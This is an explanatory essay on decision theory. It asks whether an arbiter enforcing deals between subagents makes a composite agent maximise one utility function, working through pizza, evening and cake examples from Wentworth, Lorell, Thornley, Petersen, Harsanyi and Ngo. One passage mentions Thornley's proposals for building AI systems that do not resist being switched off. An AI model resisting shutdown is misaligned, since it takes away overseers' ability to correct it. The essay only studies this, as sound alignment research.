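# Does an Internal Arbiter That Enforces Deals Between Subagents Give an Agent One Utility Function?

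## Subagents, arbiters and what counts as one utility function

A composite agent is made up of several subagents, parts that an observer can describe as having their own goals. The most familiar example is a person. On a free evening, one part of her wants to finish a report due on Monday and another part wants to lie on the sofa, and what she does depends on how the two settle the matter. Saying that a part "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it steadily pulls behaviour in one direction. Committees, companies and markets have the same structure on a larger scale.

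The two parts can settle some conflicts by trading. If an hour of work now makes the sofa more enjoyable afterwards, both gain and neither has a reason to object. Trade is harder when one part benefits before the other. Suppose they agree to rest tonight and work on Saturday. The resting part benefits first, and by Saturday it has nothing left to gain from keeping the agreement. An arbiter is the part of a composite agent that settles such conflicts and enforces deals, which are agreements between subagents about how the composite agent will choose. The arbiter can hold the resting part to Saturday's work. It can also choose one deal when several would leave both parts better off. With trade alone, the parts would have to haggle over which one to adopt.

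An agent with this kind of arbiter may come to act as if it had a single goal. Decision theory makes this idea precise.

### Utility functions and the four axioms

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser uses one such function to rank gambles. It scores each gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

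The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holiday destinations to show where utility numbers come from. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, and she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, and setting them at 1 and 5 instead would put Bangkok at 4. Comparing two agents' utilities therefore requires a further assumption. A subagent that scores an evening at 10 does not necessarily care more about it than one that scores it at 6, so an arbiter that adds up its subagents' utilities has to choose how to convert between their scales.

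In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent preferences in this way if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty breaks it |
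| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little at each swap and end up where she began |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | People cross the street for a $10 note, although crossing carries a tiny risk of death |
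| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into two gambles must not change which of the two the agent prefers | Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to one between coffee and water |

An agent behaves as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

People break independence, often without feeling foolish. The economist Maurice Allais gave the standard example in 1953. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $2,400. Many take the certain sum. If tickets 35 to 100 are then changed to pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize, although the only change was to tickets that pay the same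 under both options.

A composite agent's preferences over coin tosses can be hard to fit to one utility function. Suppose the person above ranks a restful evening at least as high as a working one. Independence then implies that she cannot prefer a coin toss between the two evenings to the restful evening itself. If she does prefer the toss, perhaps because it gives each part of her a chance, no expected-utility function over evenings represents her preferences.

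### Two subagents in numbers

The menu is the set of options available in one decision problem. Let the evening's menu hold four, with these utilities for the two parts:

| Option | Working part | Resting part |
|---|---|---|
| Work all evening | 10 | 0 |
| Rest all evening | 0 | 10 |
| Work until eight, then rest | 7 | 6 |
| Half-work on the sofa | 2 | 2 |

Each option can be plotted as a point, with the working part's utility on the horizontal axis and the resting part's on the vertical axis. The agent half-works on the sofa when the parts cannot agree, so (2, 2) is the disagreement point. The other three options lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no subagent can gain without another losing. If the arbiter can also use lotteries, the frontier includes the line segments from (10, 0) to (7, 6) and from (7, 6) to (0, 10).

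A random dictator rule picks one subagent at random and lets it decide. With a fair coin, each subagent gets its favourite evening half the time and has an expected utility of 5. Both do better than at the disagreement point, but worse than with the divided evening, which gives them 7 and 6.

Another rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each subagent's utility by a weight and adds the results. If both weights are 1, the divided evening scores 13, either extreme scores 10, and the sofa scores 4. If the weights must instead add up to 1, the divided evening still scores highest as long as the working part's weight is between 4/11 and 2/3. An observer who sees the person choose the divided evening can work out this range. The weights in it are called the choice's implied weights, because the choice would maximise a weighted sum that used them.

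### Three senses of "one utility function"

People who disagree about whether an arbiter amounts to one utility function have often been answering different questions.

In the one-problem sense, a composite has one utility function if its plan for a single decision problem maximises some utility function. Choosing the divided evening meets this test because it has the highest equal-weight sum of the two parts' utilities on its menu. Tossing the coin when the divided evening was available would not maximise any function that rises with the utility of both parts.

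The all-problems sense asks for more: one fixed utility function has to explain the composite's choices from every menu. Consider an arbiter that gives the parts alternate evenings. On Monday the person works, and turns down an offer to rest with a free bar of chocolate. On Tuesday she rests, and turns down an offer to work with the chocolate. Either choice on its own maximises something. No single function fits both, provided that chocolate is always welcome, because it would have to satisfy

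u(work) ≥ u(rest + chocolate) > u(rest) ≥ u(work + chocolate) > u(work),

and no number exceeds itself. The verdict also depends on where one problem ends and the next begins. If the parts draw up a plan for the whole fortnight in advance, "alternate evenings" is a single option on one large menu, and it may well be the best one there.

In the inner sense, an agent has one utility function if its arbiter computes that function and acts on it. A composite agent can satisfy the all-problems sense without such an arbiter. Its parts might vote or bid against each other, and an observer might be able to summarise the resulting behaviour with a utility function that isn't represented anywhere inside the agent. For an economist who identifies preference with choice, such a function is enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preference to be a judgement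 that explains choice, and for them a function that merely fits the behaviour doesn't explain the choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide that explanation, because its conclusion is only about how an agent behaves. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power, since exact maximisation would mean searching an exponentially large space of possible courses of events. A real arbiter could therefore satisfy the inner sense only roughly.

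### Why the claim needs a restriction

A utility function that may depend on the whole history of events can explain any behaviour. Given a record of what an agent does after each possible history, we can define a function that equals 1 whenever the agent does that and 0 otherwise, so the agent scores the maximum at every step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar construction to show that a suitable reward function for an AI system exists. The function rewards the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of acceptable histories, which works as long as that set is not empty. The first construction also works for a random number generator wired to a motor, so the existence of a utility function that fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system has a goal.

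Decision theorists face a similar problem with circular preferences. Someone who has them can always deny the circle by saying that an apple offered in place of a cherry is a different thing from an apple offered in place of a banana. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expected-utility theory as "effectively vacuous" as a standard of rationality once enough redescription of this kind is allowed. Some theorists accept this and treat the theory as a way to organise a description of what an agent wants. Others limit which differences count, either by requiring the simplest description that fits the agent's preferences as a whole or by ruling out distinctions that no reasonable agent would draw. The claim about arbiters is worth examining only under some such limit, because without one it can't be false.

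*A simple toy coherence theorem* restricts the utility function tightly by assuming that the agent values only the final state, so every earlier reward is zero. Without that condition, any policy is optimal for some choice of rewards, but the condition also excludes agents that care about what happens along the way. For composite agents, a natural middle course is to let the utility function depend only on what the subagents themselves care about. If the two subagents care only about work, rest and chocolate, the function can't depend on whose turn it is, and the alternating arbiter has no utility function over evenings. But if the resting subagent does mind losing two nights in a row, the function may depend on the order of the evenings.

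A useful behavioural test must also consider only utility functions that the agent's choices can raise or lower. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a stone that cannot move. The stone can do nothing to advance any goal, so it does as well as it can at every goal, and a test without this restriction would count it as pursuing all of them.

### The market without a utility function

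The debate grew out of coherence arguments, according to which an agent without a utility function is liable to choose dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* defines a strategy as dominated if another strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. If someone else gains from the agent's loss, they have exploited the agent.

*Why Subagents?*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019), offers a counterexample. An eater prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain, and likes both toppings together best, but never swaps pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. The eater is not indifferent between the two, since an indifferent eater would swap back and forth for free. The eater's preferences contain no cycle, so nobody can charge the eater for a series of trades that ends where it began. But the preferences are incomplete, so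 no utility function over toppings can represent them.

A committee of two behaves this way if one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change. Wentworth generalised this to any preferences without cycles. A committee of utility maximisers with vetoes can represent them, and the committee is finite if the number of possibilities is finite.

His main real example was markets, where the distribution of wealth among the traders acts as a hidden variable that shifts as they trade. Suppose one trader spends everything on apples and another spends everything on bread. While each holds half the wealth, the market buys like a single consumer who always spends half her money on each good and has a utility function (apples multiplied by bread). If the apple buyer comes to hold four fifths of the wealth, the market buys like a different consumer, even at the same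 prices. The market also cannot rank the two distributions of wealth, because the trader who stood to lose from a move between them would veto it. So the market can have one utility function in the one-problem sense if wealth is held fixed, but not in the all-problems sense.

Economists had known about the underlying difficulty for decades. In 1953 W. M. Gorman asked when a market's demand matches one consumer's regardless of how income is distributed. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) finds a related obstacle among agents who trade through automated exchanges with fixed pricing formulas, where the combined frontier need not come from any single utility function. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) describes a representative consumer that fits all prices and all individual budgets as impossible except under very stringent assumptions. It also proves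 that one exists quite generally for a finite record of purchases, provided that the division of income can adjust. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (2024) cites a similar result for households, going back to Paul Samuelson in 1956. An arbiter that could move resources between subagents would provide the adjustment that Wentworth's market lacks. The main reply to Wentworth, that enforceable contracts complete the market's preferences, builds on a similar idea. Wentworth also left uncertainty out of his argument and called extending it to gambles a wide-open problem.

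Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later based a general account of agency on bargaining between subagents. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), an agent's goals are themselves subagents that look after their own interests, and the agent's values develop through the deals they strike. Ngo doubts that such a coalition should become one expected-utility maximiser.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models the coalition mathematically. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The coalition's utility is a weighted sum of these logarithms, so its distribution comes from raising each subagent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying the results together and rescaling. A subagent gains from membership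 if its expected utility is higher under the coalition's distribution than under its own.

The evening example shows how both parts can gain. Suppose each part puts 70 per cent on the divided evening, 29.9 per cent on its own favourite and 0.1 per cent on the other's. Alone, each expects a utility of about −0.62. The equally weighted combination puts 95 per cent on the divided evening, which raises each part's expected utility to about −0.53. Under a random dictator, which averages the two distributions, each expects about −1.47. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging can never make one subagent better off without making another worse off, and that the same is true of their own rule when there are only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, their rule can benefit every subagent, though for some sets of subagents no choice of weights achieves this.

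A gain of this kind gives a subagent a reason to join, but not necessarily a reason to stay once circumstances change. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo had already asked what could make deals between subagents binding when nobody outside enforces them. His tentative answer was self-trust, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments gives its future self little reason to keep the ones it makes now.

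## How enforceable contracts can complete a divided agent's preferences

Vetoes protect the members of Wentworth's committee from any single trade that would hurt them, but they also make the committee turn down combinations of trades that would benefit every member. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument to Wentworth. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares's account of their argument, describes a market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice vetoes an offer that would cost her a pepper and give Bob two mushrooms. Bob vetoes another that would give Alice three peppers and cost him two mushrooms. If they accepted both offers and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would gain one pepper overall. Soares expected capable traders to find a way to do this.

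John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that subagents with vetoes have an incentive to sign contracts that complete their joint preferences, after which the group acts like a single utility maximiser. They give an intuitive sketch of the argument and leave a rigorous version to others.

### Two people and one pizza

Wentworth and Lorell cast themselves as the subagents John and David, who have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

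| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances, say three, to swap their current pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping. They swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer any other topping to cheese, sausage to any other topping, and pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom or pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to mushroom or pepperoni.

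As with Wentworth's earlier pizza eater, no utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. It would have to give anchovy the same score as both mushroom and pepperoni, because the pair never swap anchovy with either. Mushroom and pepperoni would then score the same, but the pair always swap mushroom for pepperoni when they can.

### The contract and its lottery

Before any offers arrive, John could agree to stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David could agree to stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five toppings from best to worst as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, and cheese. Each swap alone leaves the person who gave up his veto worse off, but together they turn mushroom into pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom.

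Whether both gain depends on how often each swap is offered. Wentworth and Lorell don't specify the odds, so suppose the pair start with cheese and a die roll determines each of three offers: mushroom on a 1, 2 or 3, pepperoni on a 4, anchovy on a 5 and sausage on a 6. The three rolls have 216 equally likely outcomes. The table shows how many end with each topping, and each person's average utility.

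| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 48 | 25 | 52 | 91 | 2.74 | 2.97 |
| Both waive | 27 | 37 | 61 | 91 | 2.89 | 2.95 |
| Only David waives | 48 | 16 | 61 | 91 | 2.69 | 3.05 |
| David waives, John waives with probability 3/7 | 39 | 25 | 61 | 91 | 2.78 | 3.01 |

If both simply waive their vetoes, John does slightly worse than with no contract, so he would refuse to sign. Mushroom comes up so often that John's waiver produces a lot of anchovy, and David's waiver doesn't remove enough of it.

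Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery, which the pair draw as soon as they sign the contract. In the example, David waives his veto for certain and John waives his with probability 3/7. The overall chance of anchovy stays at 25 in 216, the same as without a contract. The only net change is a shift of 9 chances in 216 from mushroom to pepperoni, and each person gains about 0.04.

The probability of anchovy has to stay fixed because anchovy is the topping David and John disagree about. If it changed, the contract's value to each of them would depend on how strongly he liked or disliked anchovy. With it fixed, both gain as long as both rank pepperoni above mushroom, whatever their exact utilities, so nobody has to compare David's utilities with John's.

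Suitable probabilities always exist. If anchovy is more common when both people waive for certain than it was without a contract, the contract can lower the probability that John waives. If anchovy is less common, the contract can lower the probability that David waives. In either case, the amount of anchovy changes continuously as that probability falls to zero and ends up on the other side of its original level, so some probability in between restores the original level.

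### What Wentworth and Lorell claim

The general argument is about a system that moves between a finite number of states and accepts a move only if it prefers the new state. Its preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three states A, B and C such that it prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

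Wentworth and Lorell claim that a system with strongly incomplete preferences can complete them at random in a way that changes the distribution of states only by shifting some strictly positive probability from less-preferred to more-preferred states. When the system's preferences are the unanimous preferences of its subagents, this shift benefits all of them.

They also claim that preferences which are not strongly incomplete already encode a utility maximiser. Such preferences may leave some pairs of states unranked, but each of these pairs can be treated as a tie. Suppose the system has no preference between A and C, and prefers B to A. It must then have a preference between B and C, or its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It cannot prefer C to B, because it would then also prefer C to A, and we assumed it has no preference between those two. So it prefers B to C, just as it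 prefers B to A. States with no preference between them can therefore share a level, and numbering the levels from worst to best gives a utility function.

Together the claims imply that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since there is always some contract that all the subagents would rather sign. Only a utility maximiser's preferences stay unchanged under contracting. John and David end up with such preferences whatever the outcome of their lottery. If both waive, they rank all five toppings. If only David waives, anchovy and mushroom tie below pepperoni.

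The resulting utility function is weaker than a von Neumann–Morgenstern one. It ranks pizzas, but its numbers show only the order, so they don't determine which gambles over pizzas the pair should prefer. Ranking gambles requires the weighted-sum theorems, which rest on stronger assumptions.

### Why the contract needs enforcement

John and David both want to sign the contract before the lottery, but whatever the outcome, one of them would then rather cancel. If only David has to waive his veto, his average utility is 2.69, compared with 2.74 without the contract. If both have to waive their vetoes, John's average is 2.95 instead of 2.97.

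The temptation to break the contract is greater once a particular offer arrives. When the pair hold an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni, keeping the contract lowers David's utility by one unit. He gains nothing by keeping it, because the swaps that benefit him have either already happened or depend on John's promise. If John expects David to resume his veto, John has no reason to waive his own. Wentworth and Lorell describe contracts, precommitment and self-modification as ways to complete the preferences, but each works only if it prevents David from using his veto. In a composite agent, an arbiter could do this by making the swap despite his objection.

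Soares thought that sufficiently capable agents could manage without an enforcer. In his example, Alice and Bob know that a fair coin will decide between two offers. One gives Alice a million dollars and costs Bob a dollar, and the other does the reverse. They cannot pay each other afterwards. Both can expect to gain enormously by agreeing in advance to accept whichever offer comes, although one of them will have to give up a dollar for nothing. Soares expected them to keep the agreement if they chose whole policies rather than single acts. Wentworth replied that no such argument would persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to trade energy on better terms. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. The contract argument therefore still needs an arbiter, or something that does the same job, when the subagents are as simple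 as organs.

### What else has to hold

Wentworth and Lorell assume, among other things, that John and David share the same beliefs about which offers will come. If the two disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive. They would also have reasons to bet with each other, which complicates the contract further.

The subagents must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. John and David sign it only for the sake of later trades, but while trading they compare just the pizza they have with the pizza on offer. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the preferences in advance and a short-sighted system then acts on them.

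Subagents that always look ahead would avoid the inconsistency, but their preferences would depend on what they expected to be able to trade. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, John and David would both want a mushroom pizza for its resale value. That value would fall as their chances to trade ran out, and it would change again if they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. A contract between them would have to set out a policy for changing circumstances, because a fixed ranking of toppings would soon be out of date.

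The last assumption is that the subagents will agree on a contract. When preferences have many gaps, they may have many contracts to choose from, some better for John and others better for David. The argument shows that they lose something if they don't agree, but not that they will agree.

Subagents may also dislike the contracting process. In the pizza example each person gains only about 0.04, so even a slight dislike of negotiating would cancel the benefit. David might also object to terms under which he always gives up his veto and John does so only three times in seven. If he minds enough, he is better off by his own standards leaving the preferences incomplete. The argument would hold again if his preferences included the process, but the composite's utility function would then have to cover ways of deciding as well as pizzas.

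Obstacles like these seem common in real markets. If traders routinely completed their joint preferences, most markets would have a representative consumer, and most economists deny that they do. Wentworth and Lorell take the absence of a representative consumer as a sign of unclaimed profit, since a third party could arrange the missing contracts and keep a share of the gains. We would also expect this absence if contracts often cost more than they are worth.

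### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any trade that some subagent ranks below the current option. He proposed another rule, Caprice, under which an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one. The agent then picks arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. Suppose John and David have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy today. Only if they do can they swap the anchovy for pepperoni tomorrow. If each can veto trades, they keep the mushroom. Under Caprice they make today's swap, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Tomorrow they may keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni, so they avoid ending up with mushroom without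 forming a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

An agent that cannot foresee tomorrow's offer might still end up without the pepperoni, but Thornley argued that it would not know what it had missed and so would feel no pressure to change its preferences. The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences, and that designer might have reasons to leave them incomplete. Wentworth answered that real agents may look ahead and still not know which trades will come. Thornley replied that such agents can treat each plan as a gamble over its possible results and apply the same rule to the gambles.

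Sami Petersen (2023) backed Thornley with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under Petersen's rule, the agent chooses among the plans that are acceptable now. If there are several, it avoids any that was strictly worse than another at an earlier point. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, and agents that follow it avoid dominated plans even under uncertainty. So Wentworth and Lorell's step from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising utility fails unless the subagents can only veto. Wentworth later became more guarded about such arguments in general, agreeing in a 2024 discussion, *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, that none of the classic theorems shows that a powerful agent must maximise expected utility.

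Wentworth and Lorell wrote up their argument after Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) still relies on incomplete preferences. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

### How much of a single utility function the contract provides

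Wentworth also objected that once an agent following Petersen's rule has settled on a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answered that being predictable is different from having a preference. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay.

Both points are right, but they concern different senses of having one utility function. The mule's plan is best according to some complete ranking, so the mule has one utility function in the one-problem sense. But it may walk to the water the next time it faces the same choice, and then no fixed ranking that puts one option above the other can explain both trips.

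If the contract argument succeeds, it also establishes the one-problem sense, with everything the contract covers counted as a single problem. Once John and David have drawn their lottery, one ranking of toppings accounts for every swap they make until the contract ends. The argument does not establish the all-problems sense, which would require the same ranking whatever offers they had expected when they signed. If the four toppings other than cheese had been equally likely at each offer, the same method would have made John waive his veto for certain and David waive his with probability 2/3. The pair would then always swap mushroom for anchovy when they could, whereas under the contract for the six-sided die they refuse that swap with probability 4/7. No fixed utility function over toppings fits both contracts. John and David could avoid the discrepancy by signing one contract before they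 knew anything about the offers ahead and never renegotiating it.

The argument doesn't show that the agent has a utility function in the inner sense. The ranking comes about because John and David have given up particular vetoes. An arbiter could enforce their contract by checking a list of swaps they may no longer block, without computing a utility.

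## Why full enforcement points to a weighted sum

John and David's contract ranks pizzas, but not gambles over pizzas. A geometric argument covers gambles too. If an arbiter can enforce any deal the subagents make, their joint plan maximises the expected value of a single function, a weighted sum of their utilities.

Full enforcement makes breaking a deal impossible or unprofitable, so the subagents have little reason to settle for a plan that falls short of the Pareto frontier. For any such plan, another gives at least one subagent more and none of them less. A subagent might refuse the better plan if it doubted that the others would keep their side, but enforcement removes that doubt. The subagents may still disagree about which plan on the frontier to adopt.

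### The frontier argument

The four options for the evening correspond to the points (10, 0), (0, 10), (7, 6) and (2, 2), with the working part's utility first. A lottery between two options gives a point on the line between their points. For example, a coin toss between working all evening and the divided evening gives the parts 8.5 and 3. Lotteries over all four options fill a four-sided figure with these points as its corners. The figure is convex, meaning that the line between any two of its points stays inside it.

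Points whose two utilities add up to the same total lie on a straight line. Moving this line up and to the right without changing its slope raises the total. The line last touches the figure at (7, 6), where the total is 13, so the divided evening maximises the equal-weight sum. Different weights change the line's slope. If the working part's utility counts double, the line last touches the figure along the whole edge from (10, 0) to (7, 6), where the weighted sum is 20. If it counts triple, the line last touches the figure only at (10, 0).

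The argument for unity goes the other way, from a frontier point to its weights. Points above and to the right of the frontier point would be better for both subagents, but none is reachable. These improvements and the reachable points form two convex regions that do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line passes through the frontier point and cannot slope upwards, or it would cut into the region of improvements. Its slope gives the weights. For the coin toss at (8.5, 3), the line runs along the edge of the reachable region, and the weights are 2 and 1. With more subagents, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

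The argument fails without lotteries. Suppose the divided evening gave each part only 4. Neither extreme evening would be better for both parts, but no weights would select the divided one. If the weights add up to 1, one part has a weight of at least a half, so its favourite evening scores at least 5, while the divided evening scores 4. With lotteries, the divided evening is no longer on the frontier, because a coin toss between the two extremes gives each part an expected 5.

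Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved the result for two players who build a machine to act for them over many steps. The players choose among policies, each of which specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. The machine may also pick a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, where a weight may be zero. If the players share the same beliefs, this sum is the expectation of one utility function. If their beliefs differ, the weights have to shift as evidence comes in.

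### One exchange rate for every decision

The weights work like an exchange rate between the subagents' utilities, and an efficient plan generally has to use the same rate throughout. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her one unit of utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns. If one person spends r units on them, Bob gets √(2r) units of utility, and his total utility is the sum of what he gets from each person's spending.

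If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If each instead spends 2 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 8 + 3 = 11 and Bob gets 2 + 2 = 4, so both are better off.

The selfish plan wastes resources because the benefit to Bob of a little more spending depends on who spends it. The last unit Bob spends on himself adds only about a third of a unit to his utility, while the first unit from Alice would add 1.4. Under the cooperative plan, a little more spending on Bob would help him at the same rate whoever spent it. Both people's decisions then maximise the same sum, Alice's utility plus twice Bob's. Treutlein proved that if each person's own frontier is a smooth curve, people who use different weights always miss some possible gains. At a corner of the frontier, slightly different weights can still lead to the same choice.

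The same holds for a person whose working part controls the weekdays and whose resting part controls the weekends. If each part applies its own weights, both will usually be worse off than they could be if an arbiter applied common weights to the whole week.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi had reached the weighted sum by another route. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, was concerned with how a society should rank its options. The theorem has three premises:

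- Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers any gamble that some member prefers and no member opposes, every weight is positive.

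Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out, and later authors supplied many others. Peitler and Schlag's version looks for pairs of gambles between which every member is indifferent. The evening has such a pair. One gamble gives a 2/3 chance of the divided evening and a 1/3 chance of half-working on the sofa. The other gives an 8/15 chance of working all evening and a 7/15 chance of resting. The working part expects 5.33 from either gamble and the resting part expects 4.67, so the person as a whole must be indifferent too. If V is her utility function, then

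2/3 V(divided) + 1/3 V(sofa) = 8/15 V(work) + 7/15 V(rest).

Her utilities for work, rest and the sofa therefore determine her utility for the divided evening. Whatever those three utilities are, we can choose two weights and a constant so that the weighted sum of the parts' utilities, plus the constant, matches them. The same formula also gives her utility for the divided evening, because the parts' utilities satisfy the same equation as hers.

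Harsanyi's theorem assumes much of what an arbiter is supposed to bring about. Its second premise is that the group has complete preferences that obey independence, which excludes someone who prefers a coin toss between two evenings to either evening itself. The frontier argument assumes nothing about the group's preferences. It needs only an efficient plan, lotteries, and subagents that maximise expected utility. But it establishes less, because it finds weights that fit one chosen plan, while Harsanyi's weights fit the group's ranking of every gamble over a fixed set of outcomes.

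If the group's preferences may have gaps, like those of Wentworth's pizza committee, a set of weighted sums replaces the single one. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon proved this in 2015 for members whose own preferences may also have gaps, so that each member has a set of utility functions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds the condition that if no member considers one gamble at least as good as another, the group must not either. The group's set must then contain a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions.

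Neither argument gives the weights a meaning independent of the utility scales. If we double the numbers on the resting part's scale and halve its weight, every weighted sum stays the same. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* cites Sen, Broome and Weymark for this criticism of Harsanyi, and shows that outside expected-utility theory we can often separate weights from scales. Within the theory, equal weights are not evidence that an arbiter gives both parts equal consideration.

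### Two cake lovers

In 2025 Ngo argued that subagents would often be unhappy with a weighted sum. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get, and they consider merging into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights differ, the merged agent gives all the cake to the one with the greater weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all the ways of dividing the cake, and the smallest incentive can lead it to give everything to one of them. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities can't do that.

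One reader replied that people with linear utilities would not mind. They value a 50% chance of ten cakes as much as five cakes for certain, so they would take the gamble if it came with slightly more cake. Suppose a kitchen can bake twelve cakes for whoever lives nearer or ten for whoever lives further away, and a fair coin will decide who lives where. If the kitchen always divides its time equally, each person expects 5.5 cakes before the toss. If it bakes only for the nearer person, which maximizes the equally weighted sum, each expects 6. If each extra cake for the same person took longer to bake than the last, maximizing that sum could mean baking some for both.

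Ngo accepted these points but thought the approach would fail whenever the bargaining was less than ideal. He also noted that if Alice and Bob toss a coin for all the cake because they prefer the toss to either result, they are not acting as an expected-utility maximiser. An expected-utility maximiser can prefer a coin toss between nothing and $2 to a sure $1, but not to a sure $2. Ngo connected this with the view of Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in values like fairness by prior agreement. Ngo also worried that the loser of the toss would go back on the deal, but full enforcement prevents this.

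Equal weights permit a coin toss that takes nothing from either person, because it scores as well as any other division, but they give the merged agent no reason to toss. Now suppose Alice and Bob have a single cake that they cannot cut, and each loses a crumb if they toss for it. Neither giving the cake to Alice nor giving it to Bob is better for both than tossing. Yet no weights select the toss, because giving the cake directly to the person with the greater weight (or to either, if the weights are equal) always scores higher. Critch's proof avoids this case by assuming that the random draw affects only the choice of policy.

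Another reader restated the frontier argument as a point about two AIs that merge. If the merger left them short of the frontier, they would do better to merge differently, and any merger that reaches the frontier produces a maximiser of some weighted sum. They might need to draw lots to decide which maximiser to become on a flat part of the frontier, but not on a curved part, and the reader expected most realistic agents to have curved frontiers.

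Ngo answered that the two may have no way to build such an agent. A married couple who divide decisions between them will sometimes act at cross purposes, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one spouse make every decision in both their interests, but the other probably wouldn't trust that arrangement. A reader suggested that two agents could jointly supervise the construction of a successor, check its program and then hand over their resources. Ngo thought this would work for programs that contain an explicit utility function, but not for neural networks that nobody can interpret. By then the dispute was mainly about whether full enforcement is possible. The readers had the stronger argument about what follows from it, at least for a single problem with free lotteries.

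### Flat frontiers

Even with full enforcement, a flat frontier leaves part of the choice open. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights and split ten cakes evenly. If Alice's cakes then turn out one per cent larger than Bob's, an arbiter using equal weights gives her all ten. To keep the even split among the highest-scoring options, it would have to raise Bob's weight by exactly one per cent. With diminishing returns, the change is much smaller. If each person's utility is the square root of the amount of cake, Alice's share rises from 5 to about 5.02.

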